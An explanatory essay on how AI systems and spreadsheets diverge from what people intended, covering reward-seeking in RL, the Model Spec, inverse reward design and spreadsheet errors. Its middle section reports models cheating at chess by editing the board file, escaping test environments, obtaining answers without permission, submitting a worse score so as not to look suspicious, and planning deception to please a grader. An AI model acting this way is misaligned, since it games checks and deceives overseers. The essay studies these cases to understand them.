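Some arithmetic makes the hypothesis plausible. Suppose developers can run 10,000 training episodes. If they spread them evenly over 10 environments, the program can practise a trick that works in only one environment for 1,000 episodes. With 1,000 environments, it can practise that trick for only 10. In both cases, it can use all 10,000 episodes to practise a strategy that works everywhere.

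*Physics of RL* considers a language model that sometimes thinks explicitly about how to get reward. Its expected reward in one environment is

p·a + (1 − p)·b

where p is the probability that the model reasons this way, a is its average reward when it does and b its average reward when it doesn't. If a is greater than b, training raises p. Training can also raise b, by teaching skills specific to that environment. If the habit of thinking about reward carries over to other environments and the specific skills don't, each added environment strengthens the habit everywhere. The rarer the habit is at the start, the more environments it needs in order to win, but in the toy model enough variety can make up for a very low starting probability.

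Moving the coin around rules out the goal "run to the end", but no amount of variety rules out "get the reward", because that goal earns full reward in every environment where the reward is correct. It is unsettled whether real models learn this goal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce evidence of models trying to please the grader in the open model Olmo 3 and could not. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for studying such questions by measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it on several models and training pipelines.

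A strategy that works across environments can also be a desirable one. OpenAI used a small amount of reinforcement learning to train a model on realistic conversations that tested traits such as honesty and openness to correction, in fields from health to engineering. It found that the benefits extended beyond the training data. The result may depend on the model's existing tendencies. In a toy model by the research group Geodesic, reinforcement learning has "rich-get-richer" dynamics, so tendencies present before it begins can have a lasting advantage, as the red cross did in the mazes.

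## The view that systems which understand people will do what they mean

Dantzig's doctor set no limit on salt because most people have enough sense not to eat too much of it. People leave such things out whenever they instruct one another, and the instructions still work because the listener fills them in. Perhaps programs go wrong because they lack the common sense to do this. If so, a program that understood people would do what its makers meant, even if they had written something else.

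### From typing errors to common sense

Since the 1960s, programmers have wanted software that does what they mean. By 1966 Warren Teitelman had written a package called DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", for a version of the programming language Lisp. When a user mistyped something, DWIM guessed what they meant and corrected it, sometimes after asking a brief question. Teitelman and a colleague later explained that users should feel they were dealing with an agent that interprets requests in context, and shouldn't have to spell out the obvious. Critics complained that DWIM was tuned to Teitelman's own typing mistakes.

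Mitchell learned to program on a Lisp machine with a DWIM ("do what I mean") command. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, she recalls typing it after an error and says that "a surprising fraction of the time, it actually worked".

DWIM could usually detect a mistyped command because the machine couldn't run it. Dantzig's program, by contrast, ran without error when it recommended 200 bouillon cubes a day. Detecting that mistake would have required information about salt and about people.

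McCarthy noticed that MYCIN had no concept of death, and he wanted to give programs that kind of common-sense knowledge. Lenat's team spent decades writing it down by hand. Language models have since learned much of it from ordinary text. A current model asked to check Dantzig's menu would almost certainly flag the amount of bouillon.

### What GPT-4 seemed to change

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that this progress should make people more optimistic. He was addressing writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had warned for years that advanced AI might take its instructions disastrously literally. In one of their stories, a person wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. In another, from the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom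 to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room.

Barnett separates two problems in these stories: producing a function that tells good outcomes from bad about as well as an ordinary person can, and getting an AI to act on that function. He thinks MIRI expected both to be hard, and that GPT-4, the leading language model of 2023, showed the first to be easier than MIRI had thought. GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions, and it generally did what he intended, even when he had literally asked for something else.

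Barnett's argument depends on people being able to consult the model's judgement. An AI that merely understood human values might lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4's plain-text answers indicated which outcomes were good, so developers could ask a later version to judge outcomes and connect its answers to another system. Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about people. He expected near-future AI systems not to fail dramatically at tasks like filling the cauldron.

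He suspects that MIRI's writers were pessimistic partly because they expected machines to master language only shortly before matching people at everything else, too late to help set the machines' goals. In 2010 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best known of those writers, praised a remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English".

Critics of Barnett's argument say that an ordinary person's level of judgement may be good enough for a chatbot but not for a system that searches very hard for the highest-scoring outcome. Such a search failed in the example of the three goods, where the incomplete score was nearly right everywhere the engineers had tested it but badly wrong for the outcome the search found. Krentsel and colleagues make a similar point about any stand-in for human judgement that a machine learns from past decisions. Two stand-ins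 can both match every recorded decision and still give different answers in the next case. Barnett answers part of this criticism in advance by saying that MIRI's own stories required only the judgements a person would make, so it would be unfair to demand a higher standard now.

### An official aim

OpenAI explicitly aims for its models to understand people's intentions. In October 2026 it revised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. One of the new version's five core values is faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI calls "the foundation of this approach". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) also describes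 a new subsection on how models should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want.

OpenAI's Model Spec, as quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), says that a model which only follows instructions literally fails in cases its users did not anticipate, but warns that a model which "privately decides" what someone really wants replaces their judgement with its own. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may suggest that they could regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of regret as a decision they have already made.

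凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, adds that OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec. When OpenAI tested its later GPT-5 models against an earlier version of the Spec, they scored in the mid-to-high 80s for compliance. It attributed some of the improvement over older models to changes in the Spec after those older models were trained.

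### Wishes that do not exist yet

How much a model's understanding can help depends on why a request leaves something out. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 198 interactive AI systems and identified three kinds of gap.

- They may not care what the agent calls the file. Any reasonable choice will do, and a question would waste their time.
- They may know that the audience will be schoolchildren but forget to say so. The agent has to infer this from context or ask.
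- They may have no colour scheme in mind, yet like some schemes and dislike others once they see them. The agent can show them a few.

Knowledge of people helps most with the missing audience, because there is a definite answer to find. The person has no answer about the colours until they compare some alternatives, so an agent can't find one by trying to read their mind. It might still predict what they would choose, but the Spec's warning about the angry email would then apply.

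This also happens when much more is at stake than colours. Krentsel and colleagues describe a manager who doesn't realise that large refunds need human approval until an agent has processed its first refund in the thousands. A model might have prompted the same thought by asking about refund limits beforehand, but it would have had to pick that question from the hundreds it could have asked.

Ram and colleagues studied how designers handle such gaps but did not test how well agents fill them. They found that current systems almost never distinguish a tentative preference from a firm commitment. An agent that treats a passing remark as a settled wish may keep acting on it for months after the user has forgotten it.

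### A written reward as evidence

A machine can allow for omissions even if it knows very little about people. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot treat its written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted. Designers usually adjust a reward until the robot behaves well in a few settings they have in mind, so the reward is good evidence of what they want in those settings but poor evidence about anything the settings didn't contain.

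In one example, a robot has to reach a target on a map of dirt paths and grass. The designer wants it to prefer the dirt and writes a reward that has this effect, but doesn't think of lava, which some later maps contain. A robot that takes the reward literally will drive through the lava if that route scores better.

The proposed robot instead considers many possible true rewards. For each, it asks how likely a designer who wanted that reward would have been to write the one it received. The researchers assume that

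P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the designer's settings, and β says how reliably designers choose good rewards. The robot then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying this probability by how plausible each true reward was to begin with.

Some invented numbers show how this works. On the designer's map, the robot can reach the target over four squares of dirt or two of grass. Each square of dirt costs 1 point, and the robot doesn't know whether a square of grass really costs 3 points or 1. The written reward sends it over the dirt. If grass costs 3, this is the better route, at −4 points against −6. If grass costs 1, it is the worse route, at −4 against −2. Suppose β is 1 and the designer could have written only two rewards, one favouring each route. A designer for whom grass costs 3 would then have written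 this one with probability

e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) = 0.88

and a designer for whom it costs 1 would have done so with probability 0.12. If the two costs were equally plausible at the start, the robot is now 88 per cent sure that grass is the expensive kind.

The same calculation gives the robot no information about lava. The designer's map had no lava, so the behaviour on that map has the same value whether a square of lava is worth −20, 0 or +20 points, and all three values remain as plausible as before. If the written reward gives lava a value of zero, the robot doesn't treat this as evidence that lava is harmless.

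On a new map, the robot still has to choose between a route with six squares of dirt and a shortcut with two squares of dirt and two of lava.

| Route | Lava worth −20 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth +20 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six dirt | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Two dirt, two lava | −42 | −2 | +38 | −2 | −42 |

A robot that is uncertain about its reward will still take the shortcut through the lava if it maximises the average of the plausible rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had it plan for the worst of those rewards, which makes it take the longer route over dirt. In their simulations, robots that planned this way largely avoided the lava, while robots that took the reward literally often drove into it.

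This caution would also make the robot avoid a new kind of paving, just as it avoids lava, because its only information about either is that its designer never considered it. The robot also needs information about which settings the designer had in mind, and sensors that register lava as something new. If lava and dirt produce the same sensor input, uncertainty about the reward won't help. A language model could do better with the paving, because it was trained on text about paving and lava and can predict what a designer would say about each.

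In both cases, though, the machine has to treat its instructions as a guide to what someone wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built this into their robot's planner, but a language model that can predict the designer's answer may not use it.

### Knowing and caring

Rob Bensinger, one of the MIRI writers Barnett discusses, made this objection in a 2013 essay with the slogan that the genie knows but doesn't care. He was answering people who thought a dangerously literal AI was a contradiction. They argued that if a machine is told to maximise human pleasure and puts everyone on a drip of pleasure-inducing drugs, it must be too stupid to understand the instruction, and so too stupid to be a threat.

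Bensinger replied that the machine might understand exactly what people meant and still have no reason to act on it. Its understanding is part of its picture of the world, and its goals determine what it does with that picture. A MIRI paper, which Barnett quotes, draws a comparison with human evolution. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't start objecting to contraceptives.

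Bensinger argued that the obvious remedy, giving the machine the goal of doing what people mean, has to be written in code before the machine is clever enough to interpret it. At that stage "there's no ghost in the machine" to work out what the programmers had in mind. If they get the code slightly wrong, the machine may later understand their mistake perfectly and still pursue the goal as coded.

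Barnett agrees that understanding what people mean doesn't guarantee a motive to do it, but he thinks people have misremembered the essay. On his reading, Bensinger's genie obeys the objective it received too exactly, without caring about the intention behind it. If he is right, the problem in the essay still starts with a requirement gap, and a better objective would help.

Language models have also weakened the timing part of Bensinger's argument. They learn to use language before developers train them to pursue tasks, so developers can state a goal in ordinary words and use one model to judge another's work. The Model Spec attempts this, and even asks models to interpret OpenAI's own instructions, "including those in this document", by their intent. But this request works only on a model that already tends to follow intent. Understanding the request doesn't give a model that tendency,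 so it has to come from training, and the previous section's experiments showed that training can produce a different tendency instead.

Mitchell doubts that knowing what people want can be separated so cleanly from caring about it. Bensinger's argument resembles the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which says that nearly any level of intelligence could go with nearly any final goal. In Quanta Magazine, Mitchell objects that human intelligence is closely tied to goals, values and a social environment, and that nothing in psychology or neuroscience suggests it could exist without them. She expects that a generally intelligent machine would have to develop its goals through something like an upbringing. She may be right about machines with humanlike intelligence, but their upbringing could still give them goals their makers didn't want. And systems without that kind of intelligence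 can already predict quite well what people want.

### Cheating at chess and pleasing the grader

Researchers have tested what language models do when the intended result and the rewarded result differ. In early 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, told models to beat a powerful chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, tried to cheat in 37 per cent of its games and won by cheating in about 6 per cent. One method was to edit the file that stored the pieces' positions. DeepSeek R1, another reasoning model, also cheated without being prompted to. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which reasoned less, cheated only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

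In one game, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, not necessarily to win fairly, so it could tell the two readings of the instruction apart. Most people asked to win a game of chess would assume they had to play it, but the model may have thought the researchers would accept either reading, since they hadn't mentioned the rules. The experiment can't show whether the model misjudged what the researchers wanted or ignored it.

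Misunderstanding is a less plausible explanation for some later cases. Krentsel and colleagues report that in July 2026 agents taking cybersecurity tests escaped their test environment and compromised outside systems in an attempt to cheat. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of OpenAI's o3 model partway through training. A user asked it for an odd number, but the accompanying data showed that an automated grader would reward an even one, and the model decided to satisfy the grader. The paper also describes a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos, in which the model obtained the correct answers without permission. It then showed a fair understanding of people by submitting a slightly worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

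These are selected examples. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI wanted to measure *reward-seeking*, the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. This is hard to see in ordinary tests because, when the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader does the same thing as one that follows the developers.

The researchers therefore changed what the models believed. For each belief, they generated about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, training manuals and meeting transcripts, and trained the model further on them. In one set, OpenAI's grader might reward code written in a certain style, and in another, OpenAI's leadership might prefer the opposite style. The documents described only what each party rewarded or preferred and never showed an AI model acting on it, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

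Setting two parties against each other was necessary because of a problem in earlier trials. A model that learned what one party preferred often assumed that the others would agree. If it then adopted the grader's style, it might have been trying to please its users. To rule this out, the researchers trained two copies of each model with opposite beliefs and calculated

gap = R(grader wants f, leadership wants not-f) − R(grader wants not-f, leadership wants f)

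where R is how often a copy shows the feature f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative one that it sides with the leadership. They checked the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, the leadership or the users. It mostly identified the right party, although on three of the four tests the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader.

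They then applied the method to four stages of an o3 training run that aimed only to improve capabilities and included no safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, the model's behaviour increasingly favoured the grader as the run went on. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and leadership.

Code style is a harmless choice, so the researchers also tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete the task only by using that tool.

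| Stage of training | Broken promises when the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Broken promises when the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A model that did what its developers wanted would have broken more promises in the right-hand column than in the left. Both versions did the opposite, the early one by 16 percentage points and the late one by 78. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model could falsify reports. In one run, the late version recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that its answers were usually graded on whether the tests passed, planned what it called "explicit deception", and used the tool.

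The late version of the model broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after learning from them that the grader rewarded finishing the task, so the documents did not teach it to lie. Its behaviour changed when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. In this test, then, its honesty depended heavily on what it thought would be rewarded.

The trend comes from a single training run of one family of models, and the tasks were short. The researchers also had to revise their documents many times to get reliable results, and they can't rule out side effects of the extra training. Two other models give some independent support. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained them with reinforcement learning that led them to tamper with the tests of their code. This is an example of *reward hacking*, in which training rewards a program for satisfying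 the letter of an objective without its purpose. On one point of code style, the gap in favour of the grader, averaged over three opposing parties, rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

### Telling the two failures apart

The results for o3 are hard to explain as a failure to understand people. Many other failures could be explained by either a lack of ability or a wrong goal. The blog post *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* gives the example of a military drone that shoots a child. The drone may be unable to aim properly, or it may have learned to shoot people in hats because all the soldiers in its training data wore them. The post classifies shooting people in hats as a wrong goal. It treats a language model's invented facts similarly, because training rewards a lucky guess and gives nothing for "I don't know".

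Aiming at hats could also be a failure of understanding. If a drone has learned no difference between soldiers and civilians except their hats, it hasn't learned what its makers meant, so it can't be ignoring their intention. To blame its motivation, someone would have to show that it could recognise a bareheaded soldier and still preferred to aim at hats.

To help separate these explanations, experimenters can tell the system plainly what the instruction left out, or change only what it believes will be rewarded.

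| Change | If the system didn't understand | If it understood but wanted something else |
|---|---|---|
| State the missing wish plainly | It fails less often | It goes on failing wherever failure earns more reward |
| Alter only its belief about what earns reward | Little changes | It follows the reward |

They would also need to put the system in the same situation beforehand, with nothing at stake, and ask it what the person wanted. If it can't answer, its later failure is little evidence about its motives.

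Each change has a weakness when the system is a capable language model. A model that optimizes for its grader's approval may treat a plainly stated wish as a hint about what the grader will check, and behave well for that reason. Telling it in the prompt what the grader rewards may not work either. Højmark and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 treated such a conflict between grader and user as a test and gave the user's preferred answer. Partly for this reason, they implanted the beliefs through training. Their experiment resembles the one in the table, but it reversed the leadership's wishes as well as the grader's. Changing only the grader's wishes would bring back the problem of models assuming that everyone agrees.

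A model can also learn what someone wants and fail to recall it during a task. Højmark and colleagues found that models that correctly answered direct questions about the implanted beliefs did not always use them in a task. In one run, the model recalled the grader's preferred quotation marks but never mentioned the leadership's preference. This failure fits neither column of the table well, and a timely reminder might fix it.

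By the first of these tests, the key-value store that used all 8 gigabytes of its memory looks like a failure to understand or recall. The agent left room for other programs once its instructions mentioned doing so, and the researchers describe no reward for doing otherwise.

Other failures would be harder to classify. Suppose an agent can't finish part of a task because a file is missing, and it hands in the rest without mentioning the problem. When its instructions tell it to report such obstacles, it does. It may not have realised that users would want to know, or it may have learned in training that answers score better without bad news. To decide between these explanations, its developers could change what it believes about the grader while keeping its instructions the same.

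According to Mowshowitz, the previous version of the Model Spec listed misaligned goals and execution errors as separate sources of risk, while the new one puts both under failures that originate with the model. He would prefer to keep the distinction. A developer who mistakes a misaligned goal for an execution error may respond with clearer instructions, which a reward-seeking model will follow as long as it thinks someone is grading it.

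## Whether spreadsheet errors lie in the formula or in what a cell can hold

An ordinary spreadsheet doesn't learn or plan, so a wrong number in it can't come from a goal acquired in training or from an attempt to please a grader. That leaves the older dispute over whether to blame the written objective or the program's representation of the world. Someone may also have simply typed the wrong formula.

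### What a cell records

A cell has a value and a type. It can also have a formula that calculates the value from other cells, and formatting that changes how the value looks. None of these records what the number represents, so a total counts a signed contract and a salesman's guess the same way.

Professionals who build financial spreadsheets use conventions to mark each cell's purpose. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents, lists the usual ones. Typed-in numbers are blue, calculations black and links to other sheets green. Each assumption has a unit and a source, with a name and date if the source is someone's judgement. These marks help a human reader but don't affect the arithmetic. To exclude guesses from a total, the author has to put the word "guess" in a neighbouring column and write a formula that tests for it.

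Unclear spreadsheets can be expensive. Poeltl and colleagues give the example of Barclays' 2008 purchase of assets from the failed bank Lehman Brothers, in which an unclear spreadsheet led a junior associate to accidentally commit Barclays to buying 179 extra assets.

### Goal Seek and the price of 15

Excel's Goal Seek tool is for people who know what result they want from a formula but not which input will produce it. Microsoft's *Use Goal Seek to find the result you want* gives the example of a borrower who knows the size of a loan, its length and the monthly payment they can afford, and wants to know what interest rate to look for. Microsoft's *XL*, an old support article, explains that Excel varies the value in one cell until the formula that depends on it returns the requested result.

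Suppose the owner of a small firm has a sheet with this formula:

profit = price × 1,000 − 5,000

A firm sells 1,000 units at a price of 10, and its costs are 5,000, so its spreadsheet shows a profit of 5,000. The owner wants 10,000. Each increase of 1 in the price adds 1,000 to the profit cell, so Goal Seek returns a price of 15, which is arithmetically correct.

The sheet treats sales as fixed at 1,000 units. Suppose that customers in fact buy less as the price rises:

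units = 2,000 − 100 × price

| Price | Units sold | Profit in the sheet | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,200 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 12 | 800 | 7,000 | 4,600 |
| 15 | 500 | 10,000 | 2,500 |

At the current price the sheet is exactly right, which may be why the owner trusts it. Following its advice would halve the profit. No other price would reach the target either, because the actual profit is

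price × (2,000 − 100 × price) − 5,000 = 5,000 − 100 × (price − 10)²

and the squared term is never negative, so profit can't exceed 5,000.

Excel's Solver can look for the highest profit instead of an arbitrary 10,000. According to O'Reilly's *Analyzing Data Using Goal Seeking and Solver*, it can also adjust several input cells, while Goal Seek adjusts only one. But on this sheet, maximizing profit gives a worse answer, although it is the more sensible objective. Every rise in the price increases the figure in the profit cell, so Solver raises the price to whatever upper limit the owner has set, even though nobody buys anything at a price of 20.

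Replacing the fixed 1,000 with the formula for demand solves the problem. Goal Seek then correctly finds no price that yields 10,000, and Solver returns 10. An ordinary cell can hold that formula, but it is difficult to find out how demand depends on price, and the sheet doesn't contain that information.

Once the sheet includes demand, the objective starts to matter. If the owner asks for a profit of 4,600, prices of 8 and 12 both meet the target, and the one Goal Seek returns will usually depend on the price it starts from. The firm sells 1,200 units at 8 but only 800 at 12, so an owner who would rather keep more customers has to specify that. The requirement was incomplete from the start, but nobody could have noticed while the sheet used the same sales figure for every price.

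Goal Seek has the error signal that Alexander's robot lacked, because it compares each result with the target. However, both numbers are in the sheet, so it will find a new price if someone edits the formula, but not if customers change their habits.

### Gene names that turned into dates

The profit sheet kept the numbers its owner entered, but geneticists had a more basic problem because Excel changed their data as they entered it. When someone types or imports text, Excel assigns it a type based on its characters. Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016) explain in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* that Excel by default converts the gene symbol SEPT2 (short for Septin 2) to 2-Sep and MARCH1 to 1-Mar. Researchers had described the problem in 2004, but Ziemann and colleagues still found such dates in the data files of recently published papers.

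Some identifiers from RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, contain an E between digits, and Excel reads them as numbers in scientific notation. The paper's example is 2310009E13, which it reports as becoming 2.31E+13, though the correct value is about 2.31 × 10¹⁹. An identifier such as 2310008E13 would look the same to two decimal places. If someone then saves the sheet as plain text, Excel writes out the rounded figure and the two identifiers become identical, so no later program can tell from that cell which one the researcher entered.

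Dates are easier to trace back to a gene, but they don't always look like dates, because Excel stores them as a count of days. SEPT2, for example, can become 2 September 2006 and then 38962. In *Gene name errors*, Abeysooriya and colleagues (2021) therefore treated five-digit numbers as likely errors too when they screened 166,139 genomics articles from 2014 to 2020. In a separate test, they imported into Excel the nearly 7 million gene names of every animal, plant, fungus and protist in the Ensembl database. Excel turned 1,544 of the names into dates, or about one in 4,500.

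The spreadsheet's rule for converting entries to dates works for almost everything, including almost all gene names. It is correct only if anything that looks like a date is a date, which is usually true in an accounts department but sometimes false in a genetics laboratory, where MARCH1 is the name of a gene. Cells have a text type that would have kept MARCH1 intact, but the user had to know to choose it before entering the data.

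Geneticists renamed the genes in 2020, before Microsoft changed Excel, according to Gizmodo Australia's *Microsoft fixes Excel feature that forced scientists to rename human genes* (2023). MARCH1 became MARCHF1, and SEPT2 became SEPTIN2. Engineers often change the world in this way to fit a program's representation of it. The new names did not correct data already in circulation or prevent errors in species whose genes kept their old names. *Gene Updater*, a paper about a tool that repairs such files, reports that 50 to 100 research articles a month still contained these errors around 2022.

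Microsoft then added an option to switch off particular conversions, though its announcement, *Control data conversions in Excel*, said the defaults would not change. In *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac*, Fifadra (2023) described an improved version for both systems. The option does not work while a macro (a stored script of commands) is running, as Windows Central's *Scientists and data enthusiasts rejoice* notes. Keeping the defaults is defensible, since most people who type 1-Mar mean a date, but geneticists who don't know about the option will still have the problem.

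### The missing COVID-19 cases

A spreadsheet can also run out of room for data. Between 25 September and 2 October 2020, Public Health England (PHE), the agency that counted coronavirus cases in England, left 15,841 positive tests out of its daily totals. UKAuthority's *PHE confirms file size issue caused Covid-19 undercounting* quotes the agency's explanation that some results files had exceeded a maximum size.

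Commercial laboratories sent in their results as CSV files, which are plain lists of comma-separated values and can be any length. Kelion reports in *Excel*, for the BBC, that PHE's software copied the lists into Excel templates. The data then went to a central system that served the contact tracers of NHS Test and Trace. The templates used XLS, a file format that Techdirt's *16K COVID-19 Cases Go Missing In UK* (2020) dates to 1987. Older Excel files hold 65,536 rows and newer ones hold 1,048,576, according to The Guardian, as quoted in FlowingData's *Excel spreadsheet limit leads to 16000 Covid-19 cases left off daily count* (2020). Excel cuts off any rows beyond the limit.

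The older limit is 2¹⁶, or 65,536, the number of rows that a 16-digit binary number can label. Row 65,537 had no possible label, so no formula could refer to it and no instruction for handling positive tests could apply to it. Nothing was wrong with the rows that fit. The process depended on no list being longer than the template, which was presumably true until case numbers rose.

PHE fixed the problem by splitting the data across smaller spreadsheets, according to The Conversation's *Why you should never use Excel to count coronavirus cases*. Moving to the newer format would have given each file 16 times as many rows. Either change makes room for more data, but neither warns anyone when a file is full. To catch missing rows, PHE needed a written rule that every row a laboratory sends must reach the central system, and a check that counted the rows at both ends. These would have exposed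 the loss on the first day, although the template would still have held the same number of rows.

### Wrong ranges and ordinary mistakes

Many spreadsheets give wrong results even though their cells contain all the data they need. In the best-known case, Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported in 2010 that average growth was slightly negative in countries whose public debt exceeded 90 per cent of national output. Three years later Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin examined the working spreadsheet. They found that one formula averaged only rows 30 to 44, although the list of countries continued to row 49. The formula therefore left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. They calculated that this mistake lowered the average by about 0.3 percentage points. Choices about which years to include and how to weight the countries had a larger effect.

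The five countries' figures were in the sheet, with the right type, and the economists had meant to include them. A formula can also be correct at first and become wrong later. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sheet that adds up the sales of Alice, Bob and Charlie in rows 5 to 7. When someone enters Diana's $6,700 in row 8, the total doesn't change. Excel's table feature prevents this by letting a formula refer to the table's whole sales column, which grows with each new entry. Slightly more structure, in this case a record that the rows form one list, thus prevents some mistakes that look like carelessness.

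Raymond Panko's *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) lists seven audits of spreadsheets in everyday use, which found errors in 24 per cent of 367 files. Most of the older audits used methods that would miss a majority of errors, and the most recent ones found errors in at least 86 per cent of files. Between 1.1 and 2.5 per cent of cells contained an original error, not counting wrong numbers carried over from other cells.

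A low error rate per cell is enough to spoil most large spreadsheets. *Correctness is not enough* (2008) gives the formula. If a proportion p of formulas is wrong and a spreadsheet has n different ones, the probability of at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

provided the errors are independent. With 100 formulas and an error rate of 2 per cent, the probability is 87 per cent.

Few of these errors are disastrous. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) reports that Panko interviewed two senior spreadsheet auditors, whose separate estimates suggested that about 5 per cent of spreadsheets contain what one of them called a "show stopper". *A Spreadsheet Auditing Tool Evaluated in an Industrial Context* (2008) found errors in 3.03 per cent of non-empty cells. A very large number of these had not yet produced a wrong result but could do so after a later edit, as with the total that left out Diana.

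Error rates vary widely between studies. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) cites a later review by Panko that found errors in 5.2 per cent of cells on average. Differences in counting may explain some of the variation. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) counts an error once, in the cell where it occurred, even if someone has copied that cell many times. An audit of 50 spreadsheets found that a single mistake affected about ten cells on average, so counting every affected cell would give a much higher rate.

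These figures can't show whether wrong formulas do more damage than a narrow picture of the world, because audits mostly detect wrong formulas. In *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008), auditors map each sheet with software, inspect every distinct formula and take the suspicious ones to the person who built the spreadsheet. They then record an error, a poor practice or no error. If the owner of the small firm believes that 1,000 people will buy at any price, the owner will tell the auditor that the profit formula is right.

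### Agents that type in the answer

Language-model agents, which do learn and plan, now build whole spreadsheets. An agent can calculate a result in another programming language, such as Python, and type it into a cell as a fixed number. On the screen, the cell looks the same as one containing a formula. If an agent had typed 5,000 into the profit cell of the small firm's sheet, the figure would have been right at a price of 10 but would have stayed at 5,000 when the owner tried another price. Goal Seek couldn't have used that cell as its target, because the target cell must contain a formula.

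Whether researchers notice this depends on how they grade the result. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) compares the values in an agent's workbook with those in an expert's. Its 321 tasks involve about 12 sheets and require changes to nearly 600 cells on average, and an agent must get every cell right to pass, except in chart tasks, which are marked separately. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the eight models, at 34.89 per cent overall, but only 12 per cent when it had to find and repair errors that experts had planted in unspecified places. In one failure it correctly defined book value per share as total equity divided by the number of shares, but its formulas pointed to the wrong rows.

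A grader that compares only values can't distinguish a live formula from a typed-in number. The key-value store that regenerated its data passed its tests for the same reason. *SheetAlign* (2026), published in November, still judges formula cells by their recalculated values. Yen and colleagues instead used a language model to check formulas and layout as well as numbers. The model detected an agent that had pasted correct results into a trading simulation of more than 1,000 rows instead of writing the formulas, and one that had added up the wrong four quarters and got the right answer by luck.

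In the first half of 2026, AI models often typed fixed numbers into spreadsheets instead of formulas. Yen and colleagues found this tendency in Claude for Excel, ChatGPT for Excel and ChatGPT Pro, though the numbers were usually correct. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) used tasks designed with 502 current and former investment bankers. On these tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 produced financial models that looked promising, but most of the key values were fixed. No AI model's work was good enough for bankers to send on unchanged. The best, GPT-5.4, met a more lenient standard, roughly "needs light edits", on 16 per cent of tasks.

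By October the pattern had changed. Poeltl and colleagues gave more than 20 agents 101 tasks, each to build a financial workbook from scratch. The hardest would take an experienced person about 33 hours. They marked a typed-in number as wrong even if it was correct, and they also checked up to 125 other points of quality on each task. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra, passed 16 per cent of the tasks. (The matching figure in *BankerToolBench* is a coincidence, since the tasks and pass marks differ.) On tasks of medium difficulty or above, the top agent got all the numbers right 59 per cent of the time.

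Most of these workbooks contained live formulas, but many agents entered the dates as fixed values. One task asked for ten years of daily forecasts. Excluding agents that ran in the researchers' own software, 11 of 14 built timelines that someone would have to extend by hand. Fable 5.1 in Claude Cowork was the only agent to answer all 130 questions correctly, but it still failed the task, partly because its dates and ten-year horizon were fixed. Better models may be only part of the reason for the change since the spring, because every agent in the October tests also received a written guide to a firm's standards.

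Clearer requests seem to help. *Back to the Future* (Uniyal, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 150 tasks with requests at three levels of detail, and the level of detail made a big difference to performance. The instructions for agents in *Skill Transfer* (2026) say to write formulas so that the workbook updates when its source cells change, unless the user explicitly asks for fixed values. That exception is sensible because a company's published sales for last year should stay the same when someone edits this year's forecast. An agent can't tell from a number alone whether it should be fixed, because that depends on what the number is for.

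### Why the agents' numbers were wrong

Poeltl and colleagues also examined every attempt with a wrong final answer and assigned each a cause.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
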